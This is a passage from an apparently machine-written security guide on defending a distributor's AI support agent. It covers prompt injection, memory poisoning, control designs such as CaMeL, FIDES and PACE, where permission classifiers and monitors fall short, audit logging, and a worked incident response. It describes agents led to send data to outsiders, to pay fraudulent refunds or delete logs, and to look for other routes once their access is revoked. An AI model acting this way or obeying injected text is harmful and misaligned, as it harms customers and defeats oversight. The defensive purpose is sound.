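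An attacker could also remove a genuine recall from the page, which might do more harm than adding a false one. The session would return "no notice", and the support agent might tell a customer that a dangerous pump was safe to use. The distributor should never let the agent treat "no notice" as proof of safety or as a reason to refuse a claim. If a customer reports an injury, a leak or an electrical fault, the email should go straight to an employee, regardless of what is on the supplier's page.

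## Checking actions before they take effect

The limit of five automatic refunds per recall notice holds even when the notice is false, because the refund service counts the refunds and nothing on a supplier's page can change its count. Other checks on an agent's actions should also be made by a component that untrusted text can't alter, as close as possible to the system the action affects.

If the distributor instead wrote "never refund more than $200" in the support agent's instructions, that sentence would sit in the same prompt as strangers' emails, and a manipulated model might ignore it. A check in the harness is better because it is ordinary code, but a script the agent has written might bypass it and reach the refund service by another route. A check inside the refund service covers all routes. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*,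 likewise argue that something independent of the agent should enforce its limits.

The timing of a check also matters. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill whose code sends whatever text the model supplies. One version of the skill's instructions tells the model to use a fixed template, and another tells it to copy a password into the message. The code is identical, so a reviewer who relied on it would approve both versions. Just before the email is sent, software can compare the actual text and recipient with what the user asked for and stop the message.

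### Fixed rules and model-based checks

A fixed rule always produces the same result for the same request. It can guarantee that no automatic refund exceeds $200, provided that the rule is written correctly and every refund request must be checked against it, but it can't be used to judge whether a photo shows the valve the customer bought.

A model can try to judge whether an action is authorised, but its answers vary from one run to the next. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, recorded the decisions of Claude Code's permission checker on 24 unauthorised actions, then submitted the same actions twice more. The checker approved 13 the first time, 10 the second and 16 the third.

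Even a model-based check with a perfect test record offers no guarantee. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) re-runs the agent's model on a cleaned version of any outside content that arrives, to see whether the model still proposes the same action. In tests on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted injections, no attack succeeded, the agent completed 76.1% of its tasks while under attack, and the false alarm rate was 2% to 5%. Attacks that were not tested could still succeed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) adds that the text that manipulates an agent's model may also manipulate the model that checks it.

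The distributor should therefore put its hard limits in fixed rules, and use models for judgements that rules can't express, inside those limits.

### Rules on each tool call

The simplest design checks every tool call against a set of rules. In attribute-based access control, the decision depends on properties of the request. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's identity, the tool, its arguments, the target address and the session history. A small client in the agent's software sends each proposed call to a separate server, which allows it, denies it or holds it for review. Because the rules can refer to history, the distributor could block emails to new addresses once the agent has opened a customer record. Adding the client takes about ten lines of code. Luo and colleagues report no benchmark results, so it is unknown how many attacks AgentGuard stops.

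General-purpose agents make such rules hard to write, because rules broad enough for every task are too broad to stop attacks. Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, has a model write rules for each task and blocks any call that no rule allows. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

1. The initial rules allow only a search for Alice's email.
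2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules that allow reading emails and posting to Slack. A solver, which is a program that works out whether one set of rules allows anything another doesn't, finds that these permissions are new. They take effect only after approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model limits posting to that name. The solver confirms that this only removes permissions, so the change takes effect automatically.
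4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if the model falls for it and proposes a rule that allows sending email, the solver detects a new permission and the approver can refuse it.

Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents kept completing their tasks, and that only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent covers only tool calls, so it does not stop an attack that changes the agent's written answer.

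Progent performed less well in tests by Li and colleagues, who were promoting a rival design. On a benchmark called PASB, it reduced the success rate of the most effective attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna only from 97.5% to 62.5%. The result probably depends on the rules the team gave Progent.

The support agent repeats the same few jobs, so employees can write its rules once and have someone review them. The refund rule would require the money to go back to the card used for the purchase, in addition to the $200 limit and the conditions for issuing a refund token.

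### Planning before reading

Even when rules restrict tool calls, an attacker's text can influence which of the permitted calls a model makes. The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, prevents this by using two models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and a privileged model that never sees that text plans the work.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on this pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs a fact from an email, the interpreter gets it from the quarantined model and stores it in a variable that the privileged model never reads.

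This protects the choice of steps, but an attacker could still influence the data those steps use. The interpreter therefore gives every value tags, called capabilities, that record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs policies that inspect the tags and allow or deny the call. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an injected email can't change the subject or body of the message an agent sends, but the recipient's address comes from the email, so it keeps an untrusted label.

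### A malicious email, step by step

Suppose the distributor rebuilds its support agent in this way. The trusted request is the distributor's own standing instruction to settle damage claims and reply to the customer. The privileged model writes this plan before any model reads the email:

```
email = next_email()
claim = quarantined_model(email.text,
            fields=[order_number, problem, bank_account])
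order = find_order(claim.order_number, belonging_to=email.sender)
if claim.problem == "damaged" and order.delivered:
    issue_refund(order, amount=order.price,
                 pay_to=claim.bank_account or order.card)
send_email(to=order.customer_address, text=status_of(order))
```

A criminal who has broken into a customer's mailbox then writes that a $180 valve arrived cracked. The email asks for the refund to go to a new bank account, and hidden text tells the agent to send the customer list to an outside address. The interpreter tracks these values:

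| Value | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the email | The sender | Untrusted |
| Order number, problem and bank account | The quarantined model's reading of the email | Untrusted |
| Price of $180 and original card | The distributor's order record | Trusted; only this customer and staff may read them |
| Customer's registered address | The distributor's customer record | Trusted; only this customer and staff may read it |

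1. The quarantined model fills in the three fields. The hidden instruction has no effect, because this model has no tools and the plan contains no step that sends the customer list.
2. The interpreter looks up the order. Strict tracking would label the order record untrusted as well, since the email supplied the order number. The distributor has decided in advance to trust the record if the order belongs to the sender.
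3. The plan reaches the refund. The distributor's policy requires both the amount and the destination to come from trusted sources. The amount does, but the bank account came from the email.
4. The interpreter refuses the call, so the refund service never receives it. The plan stops and the case goes to an employee.

The plan was flawed because an email could determine where the money went. Nikolaou and colleagues' own system, CaMeLoT, checks every path through a plan before any tool runs. With the same refund policy, it would have rejected this plan before the email arrived and prompted the privileged model to repair it, for example by always refunding the original card. The check handles loops conservatively, so it can also reject some safe plans.

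### What CaMeL costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent delegates work to specialists. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2% across 949 test cases per model. Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show what CaMeL adds for that model.

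All the remaining successful attacks involved one agent passing untrusted text to another. In a separate demonstration, a coordinator asked a database agent for details of job applicants, then told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a malicious instruction, which ended up inside the coordinator's request. Although CaMeL protected each agent, the notification agent treated the whole request as trusted and added a step to its plan that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately, after which no attack succeeded. If the distributor's support agent passes refunds to a billing agent, it needs the same separation.

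CaMeL also made agents less useful. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Sending instructions and data separately lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The privileged model writes its program before it receives any tool results, so someone also has to document exactly what each tool returns.

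The only figures here for the extra computing are older. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes the overhead to writing and interpreting the program, rewriting it after errors, and calling the quarantined model.

### Labels that follow the data

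In CaMeL, the labels support a plan written in advance. FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025), lets the model choose each step as it works and uses labels to determine which steps are still safe. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the result is labeled untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. For example, if staff may read two customers' records but each customer may read only their own, only staff may read a summary of both. A policy can then stop the agent from emailing that summary to either customer.

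In an ordinary agent, one untrusted email would make the whole conversation untrusted, and a strict policy would block every later consequential action. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted content in variables. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents, or have a quarantined model answer a question about them in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under those policies, GPT-4o completed 8% more tasks with FIDES than with a basic agent, and OpenAI's o1 completed 16% more. With the policies switched off, hiding the data reduced task completion by 6.3%, and attacks succeeded again because labels have no effect unless a policy uses them. Both models are now old, so the task results are weaker evidence about today's agents than the attack results are about the design.

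Li and colleagues' PACE system checks provenance just before each call. It records where the call's arguments came from and compares the call's effects with permissions derived only from the authenticated request. In the support agent's case, a payment to the criminal's account would be an unauthorised effect.

An adaptive automated attacker succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE, though with so few cases the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%. Li and colleagues' strongest proofs apply to a strict version of PACE, but their experiments used a looser one that can restore some calls it has blocked.

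The table's rows for CaMeL and PACE come from Li and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.6 Luna and include only the most effective group of attacks.

| Design | Benchmark | Attack success without and with the defence | Tasks completed without and with it | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGuard | None reported | Unknown | Unknown | A policy server and small code changes |
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9%, 1.0% | Reported as maintained | Approval of 6% of rule changes |
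| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 100%, 36.1% | 73.8%, 57.0% | Nearly three times the tokens in an older test |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn | 19.5%, 0% | 74.8%, 0% | As above |
| FIDES | AgentDojo | Attacks succeeded without policies, none with them | 6.3% fewer with policies off | Labels, policies and extra model calls |
| PACE | AgentDojo | 100%, 8.1% | 73.8%, 72.1% | A description of every tool's effects |
| PACE | AgentDyn | 19.5%, 0% | 74.8%, 73.6% | As above |

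CaMeL's 36.1% is hard to reconcile with the 0.2% that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured. One figure covers the most effective attacks on one model, while the other averages over all attacks on five models, and the two teams' set-ups may also differ. Li and colleagues found that FIDES made agents easier to attack on a web benchmark, which may mean that it was poorly suited to the test. PACE's results vary too. On a smaller set of AgentDyn tasks with another model, it halved the completion rate from 66.7% to 33.3%. A company's results will probably depend heavily on how well a design fits the job.

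The simplest design is also more widely available. Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 production agent systems in April 2026 and found that 14 offered policies and none offered trust labels. The distributor should start with fixed rules in the refund service and email tool, because it can write those rules now. It should then separate planning from reading for damage claims, where the steps are predictable.

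### What these designs can't stop

**Wrong data inside a permitted action.** If the criminal hadn't mentioned a bank account, the plan would have sent $180 to the customer's card. The same would happen if an ordinary customer lied about the damage. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, where untrusted text can choose between the steps in a plan but can't add new ones. Kim and colleagues treat malicious data, such as false values in financial transactions, as a separate kind of attack from injected instructions. The defence is to require evidence from another source, such as a returned valve, and to cap the loss when there is no such evidence.

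**Badly written policies.** If the distributor's policy had checked the refund's amount but not its destination, CaMeL would have paid the criminal with every component working as designed. Having a model write the policies doesn't remove this risk. Wang and colleagues cite a system whose automatically generated rules covered only 70.96% of what was needed.

**Tasks whose steps depend on untrusted text.** Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The agent can't plan the work until it has read the list. AgentDyn contains many tasks like this, which helps explain why CaMeL completed none of them with GPT-5.6 Luna.

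One possible approach is to let outside text supply facts but not authorize actions. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. A search result may supply the report's file name, but it can't add another recipient. The paper's system, SARA, kept the attack success rate at or below 0.63% on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. SARA relies partly on a model's judgement, so that rate isn't guaranteed.

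The distributor has an easier option because most customers want one of a few things. It can approve separate plans for refunds, replacements and delivery questions, and have the quarantined model choose among them. Any other request goes to an employee.

### Human approval and fatigue

At 40 seconds each, reviewing 300 of the support agent's 1,000 daily actions would take 3.3 hours, and reviewing 30 would take 20 minutes.

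A long queue also makes each review worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so high approval rates don't prove that people are careless. But in a controlled study, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

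The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts. The drop over a session is still a good reason to keep queues short. At 40 seconds per request, someone with 300 to review would pass the 50th after about half an hour.

People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had avoided individual requests by bypassing permission checks or choosing "don't ask again" for shell commands.

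For the support agent, a useful approval request would show the refund amount, the destination, the order record and the reason the refund needs review. The employee should see the customer's original email and photo as well as the agent's summary, because a manipulated agent could write a convincing summary. Approval should apply only to that exact amount and destination, and the refund should not go out if nobody responds. The distributor can also add a few simulated fraudulent requests each month and count how many its employees catch.

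### Auto Mode

Claude Code's Auto Mode replaces most permission prompts with a model's decision. Read-only tools and actions the user has specifically allowed run without a check. Edits to files inside the project also skip the check because developers can review and undo them. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage makes a fast yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. The second, slower stage reasons about the actions that the first stage flagged.

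The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Like Chrome's critic, it is shielded from web content, because it doesn't receive tool results. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations either, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. But the classifier can't always determine where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job or made it up. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Auto Mode stops and prompts a person.

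In Anthropic's original tests, the full classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft and 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Because that last sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

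Later figures look better. Auto Mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study of 1,053 testers. After Anthropic strengthened Auto Mode against attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, its miss rate on those attacks and a separate set fell from 12% to 7%.

Yang and colleagues' independent test produced much worse results. Their tasks included cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files, and an action counted as unauthorised if it affected something outside the permitted set. The checkers in three products approved most of these actions:

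| Product | Unauthorised actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The two sets of results measure different things. Anthropic's testers saw commands that were clearly dangerous. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent deletes a coworker's. The command looks ordinary and is wrong only because it breaks a rule the user never stated. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output.

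Stating those rules helped far more than using a stronger model. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence saying which objects the agent could change, the checkers missed 8% to 26% of the 132 actions, compared with 67% to 92% without it. They also blocked fewer authorised actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules included, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. Switching Claude Code's checker to the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 cut its misses from 10 to 1, but only because the new model refused to answer and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

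Companies that use Claude Code should check which mode their developers are using. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions started in Auto Mode by default on every plan. Administrators can change the default or turn Auto Mode off. Anthropic still advises human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Sorting actions

Doshi and colleagues sort what an agent may do into flows that software blocks, requires, allows or refers to the user. A company can sort its own agent's actions by asking these questions in order:

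1. Does the agent's job need this action? If not, forbid it and remove the permission.
2. Can someone easily undo it, and does it keep data where it belongs? If so, let it run automatically.
3. Can a fixed rule keep the worst total loss acceptable, using facts that untrusted text can't change? If so, let it run after that check.
4. Can a person verify it from independent evidence in the time available? If so, require approval. If not, forbid it.

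A model-based check can move an action to a stricter class but should never move it to a looser one. The sorting for the support agent might look like this.

| Class | Actions |
|---|---|
| Automatic | Look up the sender's own orders, read the returns policy, produce a report in the sandbox |
| Checked | Refund up to $200 to the original card, within the limits of 50 a day and five per unconfirmed recall notice; send a customer's own data to that customer's registered address |
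| Approved by a person | Refund more than $200, or to a different account |
| Forbidden | Export the customer list, change a customer's registered address, raise its own limits |

Some actions should also trigger a second action. In Doshi and colleagues' example, an agent that changes a meeting has to notify everyone attending. The refund service could send a notice to the customer's registered address after every refund, so that customers can report refunds they never requested.

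If the approval queue grows from 30 requests a day to 300, the distributor should first look for a common type of request that a fixed rule could decide. For example, most of the extra requests might be $240 refunds for one model of pump that customers have already returned to the warehouse. A rule could check the warehouse's records and approve those refunds up to a separate daily limit, so employees could go back to reviewing unusual cases.

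## Logging agent activity and responding to incidents

When a fixed rule approves refunds for returned pumps, no employee sees the refunds as they happen. If a refund turns out to be fraudulent, the distributor has to reconstruct what happened from its audit log, a protected record of who did what and when.

### What to record for each action

OpenAI's minimum record covers who started the work, the agent and its task, the relevant context and policy, the tool action and its destination, any approvals and enforcement decisions, and the result. The record for the cracked pump, whose $240 refund needed an employee's approval, might look like this.

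| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time of request | 2 December 2026, 10:02:14 UTC |
| Initiating person | Supervisor 114, who started the agent's shift |
| Agent | Support agent, release 31, and the name of the model that answered |
| Task | T-90412, settle a damage claim |
| Context | Email M-58213 and its fingerprint; returns policy, version 6; no saved notes |
| Tool and action | Refund tool, release 8: refund $240 on order 77120 |
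| Destination | The card used for the order |
| Policy decision | Held for approval under version 12 of the refund rule, because the amount exceeds $200 |
| Approval | Employee 31 at 10:09:40, for this amount and card only |
| Result | Paid at 10:09:43, refund service reference R-20617 |

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the email's text. Investigators can recalculate it later to confirm that the email in the mailbox is the one the agent read, so the log doesn't need to contain the email.

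At night, when no supervisor is on shift, the log's field for the initiating person should name the standing instruction the agent is following and the employee who owns it. The field can't name the customer, who hasn't signed in. Naming the last supervisor on shift would blame someone who wasn't working.

The log should also include blocked requests. OpenAI wants responders to be able to distinguish unsafe attempts that a control stopped from unauthorised actions that took effect. Six rejected requests for $3,000 refunds cost the distributor nothing, but they suggest someone is trying to manipulate the agent.

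The harness should send the task number with every call, and the refund service should store it with the payment. Otherwise, investigators have to match refunds to emails by time and amount, which is difficult if three customers claim $180 for the same valve within a minute.

### Four sources of evidence

No single system captures everything in that record. The support agent's provider runs the harness, and the distributor runs the gateway and the refund service.

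| Source | What it shows best | What it misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's audit log | Sign-ins, changes to settings, agent sessions | Events inside the distributor's systems, and any feature the log doesn't yet cover | The provider |
| Harness telemetry | What the model read and which calls it requested, in order | Actions that bypass the harness, and steps that the software didn't keep | Whoever runs the harness or takes it over |
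| Gateway log | Each call's arguments, the identity behind it and the policy decision | Calls by other routes, and what a tool did after receiving a call | The gateway's administrators |
| Refund service's log | Payments that actually went out | What led the agent to request them, and any data it read elsewhere | The service's administrators |

OpenTelemetry is a widely supported open standard for telemetry, the data that software emits about its own operation. It records each step of a job, such as a model call or a tool call, as a span with a start time, an end time and other details, and it groups the job's spans into a trace. If the harness passes the trace's ID along with each request, the gateway and refund service can store the same ID.

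Engineers mostly use traces to find faults and slow steps, and a sample is often enough for that. But a system that keeps one trace in ten has a 90% chance of losing the trace of any particular fraudulent refund. The distributor should therefore keep every trace that includes a consequential action, and shouldn't use traces as its only audit log.

OpenAI writes that harness telemetry can often help explain why an agent acted. The telemetry is good evidence of what the model read before acting. The model's own explanation is weaker evidence, because a manipulated model can give a false one.

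Anyone who can write to a log may also be able to erase it. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an insider asks an agent that installs updates to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't on the privileged IT team. The distributor should copy each record, as soon as a system writes it, to separate storage where the agent, harness and gateway can add records but can't change or delete them. Different administrators should run that storage.

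Comparing the sources can also reveal an attack. If the refund service paid 41 refunds in a day and the gateway passed on only 40, one request reached the service by another route. Similarly, the email service's own log could have shown the hidden recipient that postmark-mcp added.

Companies also have to keep logs long enough to trace an intrusion back to its start. On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. EconoTimes' *SEAL Dates Binance Intrusion to September, About Eight Weeks Before Breach* (2026) reports that the Security Alliance, a security group, dates the intruder's access to September, and that Binance traced activity on another employee's device to June. By the time of the theft, a company that kept logs for 30 days would have lost the evidence from both months, and one that kept them for 90 days would have lost June's, so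 six months is a reasonable minimum.

### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

Full prompts are the most useful records for investigators, but they are also among the most damaging if stolen. If the distributor's agent handles 1,000 emails a day, six months of prompts would contain about 180,000 emails, along with the customer records and documents the agent retrieved for them. The log would in effect be a second customer database. It might also contain passwords, which the attackers in the Salesloft Drift thefts searched for in the data they stole.

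OpenAI advises companies to keep references and details of decisions, and to minimise and protect the content itself. The distributor could do this with two stores:

- The audit records, which contain references and fingerprints but no message text, stay for six months.
- The prompts stay encrypted for 14 days, and opening one requires a case number and a second person's agreement. If an incident occurs, responders can preserve the prompts they need for longer.

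So investigators who discover an attack after a month won't have the exact prompt, but they can rebuild most of it from the email in the mailbox and the stored version of the returns policy. A supplier's web page may have changed by then, so the distributor should keep the screenshot from each check. This adds little privacy risk, because the session that reads suppliers' pages has no customer data.

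Fingerprints don't protect short pieces of data, because someone who obtained the fingerprint of a phone number could calculate the fingerprints of all possible numbers and find the match. The distributor should therefore refer to customers by an internal number and remove access tokens from every log.

### Detecting an attack

The most dependable alerts are for events that should never happen. The recall-checking tool opens only listed suppliers' sites, so an attempt to contact any other address should trigger an alert even if the proxy blocks it. The sequence of calls can also reveal an attack. The agent should always look up an order before requesting a refund, so a refund request without a lookup in the same task is suspicious.

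Refund volume is harder to judge. If the agent usually issues 20 refunds a day, 15 in an hour would be unusual, but the cause could be a faulty batch of valves rather than theft. A thief who took three refunds a day would stay below any practical threshold. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that detection software tuned to normal behaviour can miss an attacker who acts under a trusted agent's identity.

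Decoy data is false information that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Suppose the distributor adds 50 invented customers to a database of 50,000 records, and its software raises an alert whenever a search returns one. An attacker who copied 1,000 records at random would have about a 64% chance of hitting at least one decoy, and one who copied 5,000 would have a chance of over 99%. For 40 records the chance is about 4%, so decoys are much better at detecting bulk theft than a small leak. The distributor also has to keep decoys out of mailing lists and sales reports, or ordinary work will set off the alert.

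OpenAI's guide recommends monitoring but gives no detection or false alarm rates. The false alarm rates measured for AgentSentry (2% to 5%) and Claude Code's Auto Mode (0.4%) are for checks that run while the agent works. If log alerts had the same rates per email, the support agent's 1,000 daily emails would produce 20 to 50 false alarms a day at AgentSentry's rate, or four at Auto Mode's. With one attack in every 10,000 emails, a real attack would arrive about every ten days, so employees would look into 40 false alarms for each real attack even at Auto Mode's rate.

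For this reason, only events that should never happen should wake someone at night. The rest can go on a list for review the next morning. The distributor can measure its own detection rate by replaying the successful attacks from its prompt injection tests on the copy of its agent. It can measure its false alarm rate by running the alerts on a month of ordinary logs. If it replayed 20 attacks and detected them all, the true miss rate for similar attacks could still be as high as 14%.

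### An incident, minute by minute

Suppose the distributor has also let the support agent save notes for handling later emails, and hasn't yet separated planning from reading. On Monday, a malicious email leads the agent to save a false note that anyone who bought a certain $180 valve should get other buyers' contact details and a refund without sending a photo. On Tuesday, an update to the search tool accidentally removes the rule that limits it to the sender's own record. The attackers have opened real customer accounts and bought one valve with each. They start claiming refunds at 21:00 on Thursday.

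| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:40 | The search tool returns a decoy customer, and an alert calls the employee on duty. |
| 21:43 | The employee sees that the search was part of another customer's refund claim and stops the agent. New emails wait in the mailbox. |
| 21:44 | The refund service pays a refund that the agent requested before it stopped. |
| 21:46 | The employee blocks the agent at the refund service and the gateway, and revokes its tokens. The refund service rejects another waiting request. |
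| 21:55 | The employee saves copies of the logs, the prompts and the agent's notes before anyone changes them. |
| 22:15 | A search for every task that used the false note finds 14 claims. The refund service paid 13 of them, for a total of $2,340. |
| 22:40 | The payment provider cancels nine refunds that haven't settled. The other four, worth $720, have gone through. |
| 23:10 | The team removes the false note and restores the search tool's limit. |
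| Friday, 14:00 | The agent restarts, but it can only draft replies. |

To find out what the attackers learned, the team compares the records the agent retrieved with the replies it sent. The search tool had returned 36 other customers' records, including the decoy, but only 31 appeared in replies. The team has to check whether any of these tasks also used Python or the browser before concluding that the other five stayed inside the company. The distributor should then warn the 31 customers, and privacy law may require it to notify a regulator quickly.

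The team shouldn't reverse every refund automatically, because a genuine customer with a broken valve may also have claimed one that evening. If a refund has already been paid out, the distributor can ask for the money back or accept the loss.

Deleting the false note may not be enough, because the agent could have repeated its contents in later notes, session summaries or a document on the shared drive. If each note lists the task that created it and the notes the agent read during that task, the team can trace and remove everything derived from the false one. Without that history, it's safer to restore Sunday's copy of the memory and have an employee review later notes before adding them back. The team also has to move Monday's email out of the agent's reach, or the agent could read it again and save the same note. OpenAI advises testing that persistent context can't silently redirect sensitive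 actions. The distributor could meet that standard by requiring an employee's approval before the agent saves a note from a customer's email.

Before restarting the agent, the team replays Monday's email and Thursday's claims on a copy of it. The team then gives the agent new credentials and has it draft replies for employees to send. The agent gets the refund tool back only after a named manager agrees.

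OpenAI suggests using agents to help reconstruct an incident, but limiting automated responses to containment steps that people have approved in advance. An agent that reads the logs may also read emails from the attackers, so it should not be able to change the logs or send data out.

### Why stopping and revoking are separate

The refund at 21:44 went out because stopping the harness didn't cancel a request that the refund service had already received. A token that another program holds can also keep working after the agent stops. Blocking the agent at the refund service prevented further refunds by either route.

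Revoking an agent's access does not stop the agent or the work it has already started. A Python script that is already running can keep processing the data it has, and the email service can still send a queued message. The agent may also look for another way to finish its task.

The employee may need the provider's help to stop the harness, but the distributor can block the agent at its own refund service without that help. If the provider is slow to respond, the employee should block the agent first.

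OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest authority that contains the problem, so useful work can continue. But at 21:43 the employee knew only that a decoy had turned up in a customer's claim. Stopping the whole agent was sensible because the emails could wait until morning. The distributor should practise both steps in a drill and time them.

### The Binance theft

The public account of the Binance theft comes mainly from the company's report of 3 November. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that in June an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance detected the malware and replaced the computer. But the attackers had already learned about the engineer's duties and colleagues, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September,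 they contacted another engineer about a fake job and sent a coding test that contained malware.

On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of systems used by two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had taken 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets.

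After Binance noticed the large transfers and began to investigate, the attackers took $1.4 billion in bitcoin. Greig reports that Binance suspended withdrawals but still couldn't stop further thefts, and that it lost time during the attack working out how to revoke access. Binance's first public statement, *Security Incident Update*, lists suspending withdrawals and revoking an address's authorisation as separate steps. According to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), the unauthorised withdrawals lasted nearly four hours. They averaged about $26 million a minute. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

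Neither Greig nor Constantin explains what the AI tool was, how the attackers misused it or what it logged. The attackers may have manipulated its model or simply used permissions it already had. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies involvement. Binance has hired a security company to check its findings.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues that the only new element was the attackers' use of the victim's own AI. Segal says the familiar weaknesses included reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. This is commentary, but it fits the published sequence of events, most of which didn't require AI.

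Better logs might have given Binance more warning, since the attackers reached the two developers' systems nine days before the theft. If the AI tool's log had recorded who made each request and which machine it affected, an alert could have flagged an engineer's account reaching colleagues' computers. Whether that would have looked unusual depends on what the tool normally did. The attackers also removed traces of the initial compromise, so logs stored only on the engineer's computer might not have survived.

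Access limits might have helped more. If the AI tool could have acted only on its user's computer, the attackers would have needed another route to the wallet developers. A cap inside the signing service, like the distributor's refund limit, could have reduced the loss even when the credentials were valid. But the published accounts don't show what limits the service already had, and Binance reports that the attackers used an "advanced transaction-authorisation method". The evidence for rehearsing revocation is stronger, because Binance reported that improvising it took extra time.

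Segal also points out that someone who reports a suspected fake job interview has to admit to job hunting. Segal recommends promising in advance not to punish employees who come forward. The distributor's warehouse planner has a similar reason to stay quiet if the reordering script goes wrong, because reporting it would reveal an unapproved agent.

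## Keeping controls in step with new features

The warehouse planner's script did not appear in the distributor's logs because nobody had approved it. Use of an approved product can also go unlogged, because providers often release a feature before the controls that cover it. This delay is the control lag. One feature can have several lags, since its site restrictions, role permissions and audit logs may arrive months apart.

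### Why features come first

Providers change their products faster than most companies can review them. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* have entries for 15 of the 22 working days in October 2026. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched more than 20 products at a single event on 29 September.

Many of these releases are previews, but employees still use them for real work. For example, someone who gets a new agent will probably try it on that month's invoices.

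Products can gain new capabilities after they are approved. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the Microsoft 365 connector gained tools on 7 July 2026 that send email, change calendars and edit files. Previously, it could only search and read. Because it could already read private files and strangers' emails, the ability to send email completed the lethal trifecta. Anthropic kept the new tools off until administrators of both Microsoft Entra and Claude had acted.

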